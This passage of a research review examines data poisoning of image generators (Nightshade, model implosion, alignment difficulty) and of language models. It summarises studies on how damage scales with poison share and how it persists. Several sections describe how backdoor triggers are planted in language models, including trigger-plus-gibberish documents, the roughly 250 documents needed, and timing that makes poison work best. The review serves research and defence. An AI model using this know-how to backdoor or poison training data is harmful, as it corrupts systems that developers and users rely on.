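The first step does the most harm in every row, so the damage levels off. The last two models lost slightly more in the third step than in the second, but both losses were far smaller than the first. If Shan and colleagues used 50,000 clean images in the SDXL update, as their appendix states, the three shares become 17%, 33% and 50%. FID then rises by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 per percentage point, so the curve is gentler but has the same shape.

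Part of the flattening is unavoidable, because a model that already produces near-noise has little quality left to lose. If the worst possible FID is 49.4, the value for noise, the from-scratch model lost 15% to 18% of its remaining distance to noise with each additional 100 poisoned concepts, all the way from 0 to 1,000. For SDXL, the loss was 39% to 47% per 100 concepts. By this measure, each batch does about the same proportional damage as the one before, and the absolute damage shrinks only because less quality remains. This result depends on the odd FID value for noise.

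The usable-image curves flatten more than that. Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 35% of its usable images with the first 100 dirty-label concepts, but only about 6% of those remaining with each additional 100 between 250 and 500. Some of this flattening may come from the measure, since even a badly damaged model can produce some images that pass both tests by luck.

None of these runs shows the sudden collapse at a critical point that the word "implosion" suggests. More than a third of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still usable when 40% of the update was poison. But both teams went straight from a clean model to 100 poisoned concepts, so it is unknown how models trained on web images degrade between 1 and 99 concepts, or whether a critical point lies there.

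One control partly fills that gap. Ding and colleagues trained five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a single poisoned concept that made up 1% of the update. Images for the poisoned word matched the prompt 11.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% for 500 other nouns. They call the effect on other words minimal, but the clean model scored 90%. A loss of nearly 7 points for 1% of poison is steeper than any step in the many-concept runs on the same model, which is consistent with damage rising fastest at the start.

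### Number of concepts against amount of poison

In all of these experiments, each concept gets a fixed number of poisoned images, so poisoning more concepts also raises the share of poisoned images. Nobody has compared, for example, 4,000 poisoned images of one concept with 40 images of each of 100 concepts in otherwise identical updates. It is therefore unclear whether implosion comes from the amount of poison or from its spread over many concepts.

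Two smaller experiments by Ding and colleagues suggest that spread matters. In the first, they trained generators from scratch on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 tiny images in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", and added 3,000 mislabeled images for each poisoned class. With eight of the ten classes poisoned, about a third of the training set was poison, but 87.4% of the images generated for the two clean classes were still correct. The scores for clean classes varied widely between runs (62.0% with two poisoned classes), so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the model did not implode at shares of poison that ruined Stable Diffusion. Ding and colleagues think this is because ten simple labels are easy to learn, even when some of them are wrong.

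The second experiment used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The team trained a clean model on the full set, then updated it with 5,000 images from 100 classes, some of them entirely mislabeled.

| Poisoned classes | Poison share of the update | Correct images for unpoisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 72.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 56.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 19.0% |

This curve steepens, with the unpoisoned classes losing about 0.1 points per percentage point of poison in the first step, 0.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third. It is the one clear exception to the flattening, and the setup was extreme, since the last update contained no correctly labeled images. In the first row with poison, poisoning ten classes at a 10% share barely affected the others, while poisoning 100 concepts at 8% cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's correct images for untargeted nouns by a quarter. Both results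 would fit a loss that starts slowly when few concepts are poisoned, then steepens, then levels off. They would also fit a simple difference between the two models, datasets and measures.

The popularity of the poisoned words seems to matter much less. Ding and colleagues repeated the 500-concept attack on the nouns ranked 1,501st to 2,000th by frequency instead of the 500 most common. They tested both models on the same 500 untargeted nouns, and 39.2% of the images were usable with the rarer words poisoned, compared with 37.5% with the common ones. Artists who poison obscure terms would therefore do about as much general damage as those who poison "dog" and "car".

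Altering many concepts does not always ruin a model, either. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 500 concept pairs in one model while its normal pictures stayed good, though most of the other attacks they tested did more harm as the number of pairs grew. Their attackers controlled the training, which someone who only posts images online cannot do. The result still suggests that implosion is a side effect of conflicting training data rather than an inevitable result of changing enough concepts.

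### What attention maps show when untargeted prompts fail

Ding and colleagues also mapped how each word in a prompt influences the image. They averaged a word's influence on each region over the cross-attention layers and the denoising steps, which gives a grayscale map that is brightest where the word mattered most. For the prompt "a photo of bird", a healthy model's map shows the outline of a bird.

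When Shan and colleagues poisoned a single concept, its map took the shape of the wrong object. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20,000 images, including 200 that tied "bird" to chandeliers, and the map for "bird" then had the outline of a chandelier. When the poison tied "fish" to bicycles instead, the map for "bird" still had the outline of a bird. Poisoning "hat" and "handbag" produced maps shaped like a banana and a fork, respectively. In these cases the link between word and picture still works, but it leads to the wrong picture.

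Ding and colleagues increased the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500 and tracked the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", two words far in meaning from any poisoned one. The bright areas gradually broke up into scattered dots, and the pictures became incoherent. The same thing happened in a model trained from scratch, both for "turtle", which was clean, and for "apple", which the team had linked to hats. So an imploded model no longer draws hats for "apple", because it has lost the false link along with the true ones.

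Prompts with two objects show that the problem is general. For "a photo of book under the clock", the cross-attention maps for "book" and "clock" were both noise and looked almost the same. The cross-attention layers no longer distinguished the two words, so they could not guide one part of the picture toward a book and another toward a clock.

Shan and colleagues had already suggested why attacks might also affect words they don't target. Generators first form a rough picture, such as a medium-sized animal, and then refine it into a dog. Many concepts share those rough features, so each attack may damage them slightly and hundreds may damage them badly. The maps are consistent with this but do not prove it, because they show what a broken model looks like and the published examples cover only a few words. Ding and colleagues checked by hand that most of the maps in their main experiment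 followed the noisy pattern, but did not report a number.

### What these shares would mean at web scale

Each concept had only 40 or 100 poisoned images, but together these made up between 8% and 50% of the updates, and a poisoner would find such shares very hard to reach in a large scrape. Shan and colleagues count 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, and 8% of that is 48 million images. Nightshade needed 94 seconds for each image, so one graphics card would take about 143 years to make them.

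The model trained from scratch degraded at much lower shares of poison. Its FID rose from 17.2 to 22.5 when only 1% of the data was poison, the smallest share in any of these many-concept runs. One percent of LAION-Aesthetic is still 6 million images.

Poisoning more words doesn't solve the problem. The captions in LAION-Aesthetic contain 22,833 distinct valid English words. Making 100 poisoned images for each word would produce about 2.3 million images, or 0.4% of the dataset. If FID rose with the poisoned share at the same rate as in the first step of the from-scratch run, it would increase by about 2 points. This estimate is rough because that run had 1 million images and 100 concepts, and a dataset 600 times larger has far more clean images of each concept.

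If a developer samples the web at random, a small update is no easier to poison than a large one. The share of poisoned images will be about the same as on the web, whether the update contains 50,000 images or 500 million. Shares near 8% are more plausible when a developer collects images from a few places where many people use poisoning tools, such as a site popular with illustrators. To reach 8%, an update of 50,000 images from there would need 4,000 poisoned ones, spread over many subjects.

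The measured curves may not apply to current generators, which have different designs and recaptioned training data. Nearly all of the curves come from the Chicago lab, and the Nightshade and implosion papers share four authors, including both lead authors. No outside group appears to have repeated the many-concept experiment on a generator newer than SDXL using poison that enters only through the training images.

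## Theory of how damage grows with the poisoned share

On web data, most measured curves of damage against poison share rise quickly and then flatten. Two theories try to explain how damage depends on the amount of poison. Ding and colleagues developed one for image generators, mainly to explain implosion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) presents the other, for language models, and gives a formula for damage as a function of the poison share.

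### Alignment difficulty

Ding and colleagues treat training the cross-attention layers as matching two graphs. Each point in the text graph is a caption's vector, each point in the image graph is an image's vector, and the lines between points record how similar they are. Each training pair links a point in one graph to a point in the other. The model has to use these links to learn a matching that also works for new prompts.

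Alignment difficulty (AD) estimates how hard a training set T of N pairs makes this task:

$$AD(T)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i}D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its caption, and each D is a distance between 0 and 1. The first sum, the feature term, is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second, the structure term, compares every two image-caption pairs and measures how much the distance between the images differs from the distance between the captions. If two captions both mention a dog but one image shows a cat, the captions are close and the images are not, which adds to the total. The team set the weight α to 0.8, following earlier work on matching graphs, and measured all distances with CLIP.

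Suppose a share s of the training set pairs the word "dog" with pictures of cats. The most that AD can rise is roughly

$$\alpha s+2(1-\alpha)\,s\left(\frac{n_{\text{dog}}+n_{\text{cat}}}{N}-s\right)$$

where the two n's count the training images for each concept. The structure part is tiny because a mislabeled cat conflicts only with other pairs about dogs or cats. If s is 1% and the two concepts make up 2% of the set, the feature part is 0.008 and the structure part is 0.00004. A clean sample of LAION-Aesthetic has an AD of 0.441, so one poisoned concept hardly changes it. Ding and colleagues conjecture that a model can therefore learn such a set as well as a clean one, false link included. This would explain why a model with one poisoned concept draws cats for "dog" and still draws good pictures of most other things.

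Poisoning more concepts increases both the total share of poison and the feature term. The team proved a theorem for an idealized case in which two samples have distance 0 if they belong to the same concept and distance 1 otherwise. If each poisoned concept gets a fixed number of poisoned images, the poison can be chosen so that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts.

The theorem is fairly weak. It shows only that such a choice exists, and real concepts such as "dog" and "wolf" are not cleanly separated. It also lets the total amount of poison grow with the number of concepts, so, like the experiments, it can't separate the effect of poisoning more concepts from the effect of adding more poison. The feature term is an average over pairs, so 4,000 equally mismatched pairs raise it by the same amount whether they concern one word or a hundred.

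Ding and colleagues conjecture that implosion happens when AD exceeds what the model can learn. The model then produces a weighted average of all the images tied to a word, which may not look like anything. They can't say where the limit lies, because it depends on the model's design and how it represents text and images. They also warn against comparing AD values between datasets, and their formula doesn't cover updates to a model that is already poisoned.

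### Alignment difficulty against measured damage

The team calculated AD for the training sets in its many-concept experiments. The table compares these values with the share of usable images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Poisoned concepts | AD, dirty-label | Usable images | AD, clean-label | Usable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 88.4% | 0.441 | 88.4% |
| 100 | 0.470 | 57.6% | 0.446 | 66.3% |
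| 250 | 0.515 | 41.6% | 0.453 | 55.2% |
| 500 | 0.592 | 35.6% | 0.465 | 47.3% |

Within each kind of poison, models with higher AD produce fewer usable images, as the theory predicts. But in the dirty-label runs, AD rises almost linearly with the poison share, while most of the damage comes at the first step. Any limit for this model would therefore have to lie in the untested range below 100 concepts.

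AD also fails to predict damage across kinds of poison. The clean-label set with 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than the dirty-label set with 100, yet it left fewer usable images. The first 100 clean-label concepts raised AD by only 0.005 but reduced the share of usable images by 22 percentage points. The likely reason is that CLIP still matches a clean-label photo to its caption, while the generator trains on the photo's misleading latent. AD therefore probably misses much of the harmful mismatch. The calculation also doesn't involve the generator, so it gives the same values for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which degraded very differently on the same data.

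The structure term also departed from the idealized case. It fell slightly in the dirty-label runs, from 0.149 to 0.144, so the feature term accounts for the entire rise in AD. Ding and colleagues think that randomly chosen targets push the structure in directions that partly cancel, and that web data already has a complicated structure.

The ImageNet experiment fits the idea of a limit much better. AD rose from 0.354 to 0.397, 0.569 and 0.773 as the team poisoned 10, 50 and 100 classes. For each 0.1 of added AD, the unpoisoned classes lost about 3 percentage points of correct images up to 10 poisoned classes, 9 from 10 to 50, and 18 from 50 to 100. On CIFAR10, AD nearly tripled with eight of the ten classes poisoned, and the model did not implode. AD is therefore useful for ranking training sets of the same type, but not yet for predicting how much damage a given amount of poison will do.

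### Why smooth training implies a square law

Halder and colleagues studied general quality instead of attack success. They trained language models from scratch on web text with varying shares of poison and measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Damage Δ is the relative increase in perplexity over a clean model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads).

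They first proved what to expect if training is smooth. Picture the loss on clean data as a bowl, with the trained model at the bottom. Poison adds a second bowl with its bottom somewhere else. In one dimension, let the clean loss be $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ and the loss on poison $\tfrac12 h(\theta-b)^2$, where θ is the model's single weight. With a poison share s, the training loss is

$$(1-s)\,\tfrac12 h\theta^2+s\,\tfrac12 h(\theta-b)^2$$

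Its lowest point is at θ = sb, so the model moves in proportion to the share. The clean loss there is $\tfrac12 hb^2s^2$. The bottom of a bowl is flat, so a small move costs almost nothing, and twice the move costs four times as much. With many weights the result is

$$\Delta\approx\frac{s^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

where H and G describe the curvature of the clean training loss and the evaluation loss, and g is the extra pull of the poison on the weights.

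The proof assumes that the loss is smooth enough to write as a power series, that it curves upward in every direction, and that the model sits at the minimum of both the training loss and the evaluation loss. Real models often miss that minimum because training stops early or because the evaluation data differ from the training data. The evaluation loss then has a slope where the model sits, and damage grows in direct proportion to the poisoned share s. Under the smoothness assumption, damage can therefore grow with s or s², but not with a power in between, such as s to the 1.4.

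### The exponents in trained language models

The team trained five models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. The poison consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained the same rare character ten times. The reply was random gibberish in one version and a French translation of English text in the other.

Damage on clean text, $\Delta$, followed a power law in the poisoned share $s$, $\Delta\approx Cs^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$. During training, the fitted exponent started near 1, then fell toward 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of each model's planned training, larger models had a higher exponent and a higher constant $C$.

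Damage compounds within one training set only if the exponent $a$ is above 1, so that each added poisoned example does more harm than the one before. Doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by $2^a$, which is 4 for an exponent of 2, 2 for an exponent of 1 and about 1.5 for an exponent of 0.6. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 100, 10 and about 4, respectively. Exponents below 1 also make cleaning less effective. Removing nine tenths of the poison would remove 99% of the damage with an exponent of 2, but only about 75% with an exponent of 0.6.

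### How rare, informative examples change the exponent

Halder and colleagues trace the fractional exponents to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Suppose a training method limits how strongly any single example can influence the model, with a cap τ. A low cap protects against poison but discards part of what the rare examples teach. A high cap keeps that information but lets poisoned examples pull harder. The model's total error in its weights is then roughly

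$$\text{shift}\approx\tau^{-\beta}+s\,\tau^{\gamma}$$

where β describes how quickly the lost information shrinks as the cap rises and γ how quickly the influence of poison grows. The cap that balances the two is proportional to $s^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Since damage is the square of the shift, its exponent is

$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

Suppose β and γ are both 1. With 1% poison, the best cap is 10 and the shift is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With 4% poison, the best cap is 5 and the shift is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Four times the poison doubles the shift and quadruples the damage, so the exponent is 1. The square law would give sixteen times the damage. If extreme examples carry little information, β is very large and the exponent returns to 2.

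The team also solved a simplified regression model exactly. In it, each example informs one weight, and the chance that an example's strength exceeds t is $t^{-q}$. With q = 3, one example in 1,000 has a strength above 10. When there are only a few examples per weight, damage is $\tau^{-q}+s\tau^2$ up to constant factors, and the best cap gives an exponent of q/(q+2), or 0.6 for q = 3. When there are many examples per weight, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, or 1.33 for q = 3. Simulations agreed with both formulas for q from 1.5 to 4.

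The two cases differ because of dilution. When only a handful of examples affect a weight, a single poisoned one can ruin it, and the poison share determines how many weights are ruined. When thousands of examples affect each weight, every weight gets a little poison that the clean examples mostly outweigh. Concept sparsity in image datasets looks similar, because a rare concept has few clean images to outweigh the poison. This is only an analogy, because nobody has derived the exponent for an image generator.

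Applying the theory to real language models takes further assumptions. Ordinary training has no explicit cap τ, but Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts as one. Models learn quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat, so stopping at a given time leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found that very flat directions are common, with a measured tail exponent of about 0.33. With their simplest assumptions for the other quantities, their formula gives a ≈ 1.14, so doubling the poison would multiply the damage by 2.2.

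The theory gives a fractional exponent only when training lasts longer for smaller poison shares, but the team compared models at the same training time. At a fixed time, their formula reduces to one term proportional to s and another proportional to s². If both terms add damage, the slope always lies between 1 and 2, so their sum can look like a fractional power over a limited range. For example, $s+50s^2$ grows by a factor of 2.7 when s goes from 1% to 2%, which looks like an exponent of 1.4. The formula can't give the slopes below 1 in the smaller models, which may come from some other effect, such as damage leveling off at high shares.

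### Exponents in the image experiments

The same calculation gives an exponent for each step of an image generator's curve. The exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which damage grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the poison share grew. The table lists these exponents for the many-concept experiments, with damage measured from the clean model and 100,000 clean images assumed for the SDXL update.

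| Damage measured | Poison shares | Exponent at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in FID, trained from scratch | 1%, 2.4%, 4.8%, 9.1% | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Rise in FID, SDXL update | 9%, 20%, 33% | 0.8, 0.5 |
| Usable images lost, SD 1.5 dirty-label | 8%, 20%, 40% | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Correct images lost in unpoisoned classes, ImageNet | 10%, 50%, 100% | 1.7, 1.7 |

On web data, every exponent is below 1 and falls as the poison share rises, so a single power law doesn't describe any of these curves. The ImageNet results are much closer to the square law, with the same exponent across both steps. But the first loss on ImageNet was only 1.1 percentage points, and if it had been 2 points, the first exponent would be about 1.3.

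These figures do not refute the square law, which applies only to a model's loss at small amounts of poison. Most of the experiments used large amounts, and FID and usable images both have limits that flatten the curve.

The best evidence at a low share comes from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs with a single poisoned concept. Those runs lost nearly 7 points on untargeted nouns at a 1% share. Comparing that with the 24-point loss at an 8% share gives an exponent of about 0.6. If damage grew with the square of the share, a 24-point loss at 8% would imply a loss of less than half a point at 1%. The comparison is imperfect because the 1% share was aimed at one concept and the 8% share at 100.

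### Random corruption that improves generators

Some errors in training data do no harm. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 image generators on randomly corrupted data. For ImageNet, they changed some images' labels to other classes at random, and for Conceptual Captions, they swapped captions between randomly chosen images. They corrupted between 2.5% and 20% of the data and scored 50,000 generated images from each model.

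Models with up to 7.5% corruption did better than clean ones on FID and on most other measures of quality and diversity. At higher levels nearly all the measures got worse, although some stayed better than for the clean model. On ImageNet, the model with 2.5% corruption had a worse FID than the clean model after 10,000 training steps (77.9 against 71.5) but a better one after 150,000 (8.98 against 10.12). Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a transformer-based generator, and when they used GPT-4 to write incorrect captions instead of swapping captions.

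They explain this with a simplified model in which each class is a cloud of points. A generator that learns a class from a limited number of images tends to reproduce those images too closely, so its cloud is too narrow. Slight label noise widens it. In their theorem, the noise brings the generated images closer to the true distribution by at least order $\gamma^2d/n$, where γ is the strength of the noise, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training images in the class. The result holds only if γ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guaranteed benefit and the allowed noise therefore both shrink as a class gets more images, and web datasets have far more images of common concepts than ImageNet does.

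The paper's own method supports the idea that the benefit comes from the blurring rather than the wrong labels. Adding a little random noise to the label vectors at every training step lowered FID from 9.44 to 6.91, while fixed wrong labels lowered it only to 8.44.

*Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras and Klivans, 2025) improved generators with blurred, heavily compressed and otherwise low-quality pictures that developers often discard. It used a training method designed to handle differences in image quality, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would tolerate such pictures.

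### Why random errors and targeted damage can coexist

ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, so with 2.5% random corruption, around 30 images labeled "dog" show something else. These come from nearly 1,000 other classes, and no single class is likely to supply more than one or two, so the model has no consistent false link to learn. A poisoner who added 30 pictures of cats labeled "dog" would give the model 30 examples of the same error. That is close to the amount Nightshade needed when Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, about 2% of a concept's clean images.

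The measures differ as well. Chen and colleagues report averages over all classes, and one ruined class out of 1,000 would barely change them.

In the bowl picture, bad data can also improve a model that is not at the lowest point of the evaluation loss, because it can push the model downhill as well as uphill. Small numbers of random label errors seem to push a generator downhill, toward more varied images. But the gibberish in the language-model experiments raised perplexity on clean text, so not all random-looking data helps.

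Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with alignment difficulty. Swapping 7.5% of the captions should raise the feature term about as much as the dirty-label poison that made up 8% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 update, because both pair images with captions that don't fit them. Yet the swapped captions improved the generators, while the poison reduced the number of usable images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by about a third. The setups differ in that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch and scored their images differently. The poison was also coordinated, with all 40 images for a word showing the same wrong object, and the feature term does not account for this. Neither team trained the same generator on 8% random errors and on 8% coordinated ones, which would show how much the coordination matters.

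## Training on one scrape after another

A developer with a new scrape can add it to the earlier ones and train a new model from scratch on all of them, or continue training the old model on only the new images. When training from scratch, the outcome depends on whether damage increases with the share of poisoned images or with their number. In continued training, it also depends on how much of the old damage remains after each update.

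### Count and share in a growing collection

Suppose each scrape brings 100,000 clean images of one concept and 1,000 poisoned ones. After five scrapes, the collection holds 500,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, which is still one poisoned image for every 100 clean ones. If serious damage requires 5,000 poisoned images, however many clean ones there are, it occurs at the fifth scrape, but if it requires poisoned images equal to 2% of the clean ones, it never occurs.

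Use of poisoning tools may also rise or fall. The table shows the total number of poisoned images in the collection, both as a count and as a percentage of the clean images. In the rising case, each scrape adds 1,000 more poisoned images than the previous one. In the falling case, each adds 200 fewer.

| Scrapes collected | Clean images | Steady supply | Rising supply | Falling supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
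| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2,000 (1%) | 3,000 (1.5%) | 1,800 (0.9%) |
| 3 | 300,000 | 3,000 (1%) | 6,000 (2%) | 2,400 (0.8%) |
| 4 | 400,000 | 4,000 (1%) | 10,000 (2.5%) | 2,800 (0.7%) |
| 5 | 500,000 | 5,000 (1%) | 15,000 (3%) | 3,000 (0.6%) |

Both rules predict serious damage at the third scrape when the supply is rising, and neither predicts serious damage at any scrape when it is falling. They disagree when poisoned images accumulate about as fast as clean ones.

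If the supply of poisoned images is rising, a developer who trains only on the latest scrape reaches 2% one scrape earlier than one who keeps every scrape, because older, cleaner images don't dilute the poison. But the accumulated collection retains old poison after people stop making it. If it reached 2% after five scrapes, it would take five clean scrapes of the same size to get back to 1%.

Successive scrapes also collect many of the same files. If nothing on the web changed, five scrapes would produce five copies of the same 1,000 poisoned images and 100,000 clean ones. Removing duplicates would cut the poisoned images from 5,000 to 1,000 but leave their share of the data unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured whether copies do as much harm as new poisoned images in an image generator. In language models, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that one pass over a large fine-tuning set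 and ten passes over a small one had similar effects for the same number of training steps. Copies may therefore have nearly as much effect as new examples.

Removing duplicates can also change the share of poisoned images. If each clean image appears on three sites and each poisoned one on a single site, poisoned images that equal 0.33% of the clean ones before the cleanup will equal 1% after it. The share falls instead if people repost the poisoned images more. And if an artist uploads an altered version of a picture that is already online, a filter for near-duplicates will probably keep only one of the two.

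### What image experiments suggest

For models trained from scratch, the evidence suggests that damage depends more on the poisoned share of a concept's data than on the number of poisoned images. Shan and colleagues consistently needed poison equal to about 2% of a concept's clean data to reach 90% success, though smaller amounts still do some harm. In the model they trained from scratch, concepts had an average of 2,260 related clean images, and 50 Nightshade images, or 2.2% of that, gave a success rate of 70% to 80%. If poison stays at 1% of a concept's clean data, the damage would probably be partial and wouldn't get worse with each scrape.

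The same study also continued training pretrained generators, which had already learned from over 400 times as many clean images per concept as the model trained from scratch. In both cases, 1,000 dirty-label images were enough to push the attack's success rate, as measured by a classifier, above 90%, so extensive clean training seems to offer little protection.

A random update may still contain very few poisoned images. If poisoned images equaled 1% of the roughly 104 dragon-related images in an update of 100,000, each update would add about one. Fifty updates would add about 50 poisoned images and 5,200 clean ones, so damage would build up only if the clean images repaired very little of it.

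### A near-constant count in language models

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models and concerns a different kind of harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The goal was a model that writes normally until a trigger phrase appears and then produces gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

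They trained 72 models from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The results barely changed when the team trained the two smallest sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text. This makes it less likely that the effect of dilution was hidden because larger models learn from fewer examples.

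Another of their experiments is closer to a series of updates. They took a model with 6.9 billion parameters at three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each version on batches of only poisoned text, with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Four of these batches were enough to make the trigger work at all three points, so four times as much clean training gave no visible protection.

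The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly the same in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to exceed 80% success at all three sizes. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a set 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success.

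The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the developer trains. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) to a sixteenth. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of consecutive training steps that include poison. In their fine-tuning tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, poison worked best when they spread it evenly through training instead of putting it at the start or the end. A little poison in every scrape might therefore plant a trigger efficiently, though updates far apart are not the same as one run.

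### Why a trigger and a swapped concept may follow different rules

The difference probably arises because an invented trigger phrase almost never appears in ordinary text, so more clean text gives the model nothing that contradicts the backdoor. Clean photos of dogs do contradict the claim that dogs look like cats, so adding more of them makes the false link harder to learn.

If this explanation is right, poison aimed at a made-up word, or at an artist named in very few captions, would follow the count rule more closely than poison aimed at "dog". Nobody seems to have tested this by holding the poison count fixed while adding clean images whose captions don't mention the target.

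Neither rule covers a general loss of quality. Souly and colleagues found almost no change on seven standard language tests after poisoning, as an attacker hiding a backdoor would want. Halder and colleagues measured general quality and found that the relation between damage and poison share changed with model size and training time. The fixed count of 250 documents therefore can't be used to estimate how many poisoned images it takes to make a generator implode.

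Both rules also assume that clean data never strengthens the poison's effect, but *Homeopathic Learning* found that it sometimes does. In its experiments, fine-tuned language models were again poisoned to switch to German after a trigger, and diluting the poisoned data could strengthen that behavior. Dilution had this effect when the clean examples were number sequences, but not when they were all general instructions. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in image generators, where the poison is usually visual.

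### When the poisoning stops

Whether separate doses of poison can add up depends on how long the earlier damage lasts. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images, then continued training it on random clean images from LAION-5B. After 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because a random sample contains few images of any one concept. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, 200,000 images include about 200 that mention dogs, fewer than the 500 poisoned ones. The initial dose was also about five times what Nightshade needed for a successful attack, so much of the damage may not have shown up in the success rate, which can't exceed 100%. A model with just enough poison to fail might recover faster.

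Ding and colleagues tested whether a model could recover from implosion through further training on clean images. They started with a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that had 500 concepts poisoned with clean-label images. A healthy model's images matched the prompt 90% of the time, and the last column shows how much of the gap to that figure remained.

| Further clean images | Images that match the prompt | Remaining damage |
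|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% | 50% |

The first 5,000 images repaired more than a quarter of the damage, while the last 10,000 repaired about 5% of it. If every 5,000 images had repaired 28% of the remaining damage, as the first 5,000 did, only 14% would have been left at the end. Some of the damage is evidently much harder to repair than the rest.

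This matters for the simple equation in which a fraction r of the damage survives each round. If 30,000 clean images came between poisoned updates, r would be about one half, and equal doses would never do more than twice the harm of one. But the equation assumes that old damage keeps fading at the same rate. If each dose leaves some damage that persists, the total could rise well past that limit. No experiment has run long enough to show whether this happens.

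Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to the last clean version of a model is probably more efficient than repairing a broken one. Shan and colleagues also consider returning to an older version one of the few options after poisoning. This works well against a sudden attack. But if every scrape has contained a little poison, there may be no clean version, only less damaged ones. Going back also discards whatever the model learned from later updates.

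Poisoned language models also partly recover with clean training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor using several mixes of clean and poisoned batches. All the resulting backdoors had nearly perfect success rates at first, but they faded at different speeds. A developer who tests only once, right after an update, could therefore miss differences in how long the damage lasts.

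Clean data repairs a model much faster when it contradicts the poison directly. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples eventually brought the success rate of a Llama backdoor close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, just 100 examples that answered German questions in English cut the success rate of a German backdoor to below 30%, although the two tests used different models and backdoors. Similarly, a few hundred clean dog photos might repair a poisoned "dog" concept better than a large random sample, but the image studies tested only random samples.

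*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much of a subtler kind of poison survives later training. The poison was hidden in public online discussions and made language models favor one entity over another. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after instruction tuning (further training on questions and answers). In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest model kept 1.8 of 3.0 points, a larger share. These results come from a single round of instruction tuning, which is a different process from updating a model on a new scrape.

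### Repeated exposure to false facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied what happens when a language model that has already learned a fact is trained further on text that contradicts it. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 facts, such as the capital of France. For each fact they chose a plausible false answer (Marseille, in this case) and had the true and false versions written in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then varied the share of the training text that was false.

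| Share of false text | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

On average, the rate of false answers rose roughly in proportion to the share of false text, with no sign that each added portion did more harm than the last. When half of the text was false, the models repeated the falsehood in less than a third of their answers. The abstract reports a rate above 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text, but the detailed results show this only at the top of that range.

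The model's answers on individual facts changed less smoothly. A model would keep preferring the correct answer through a long stretch of training, then switch quite suddenly to the false one. With entirely false text, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. If image generators behave the same way, a developer could test a model after several updates, see no change in its images for "dog", and then find them broken after the next update. An average over many concepts would hide these jumps.

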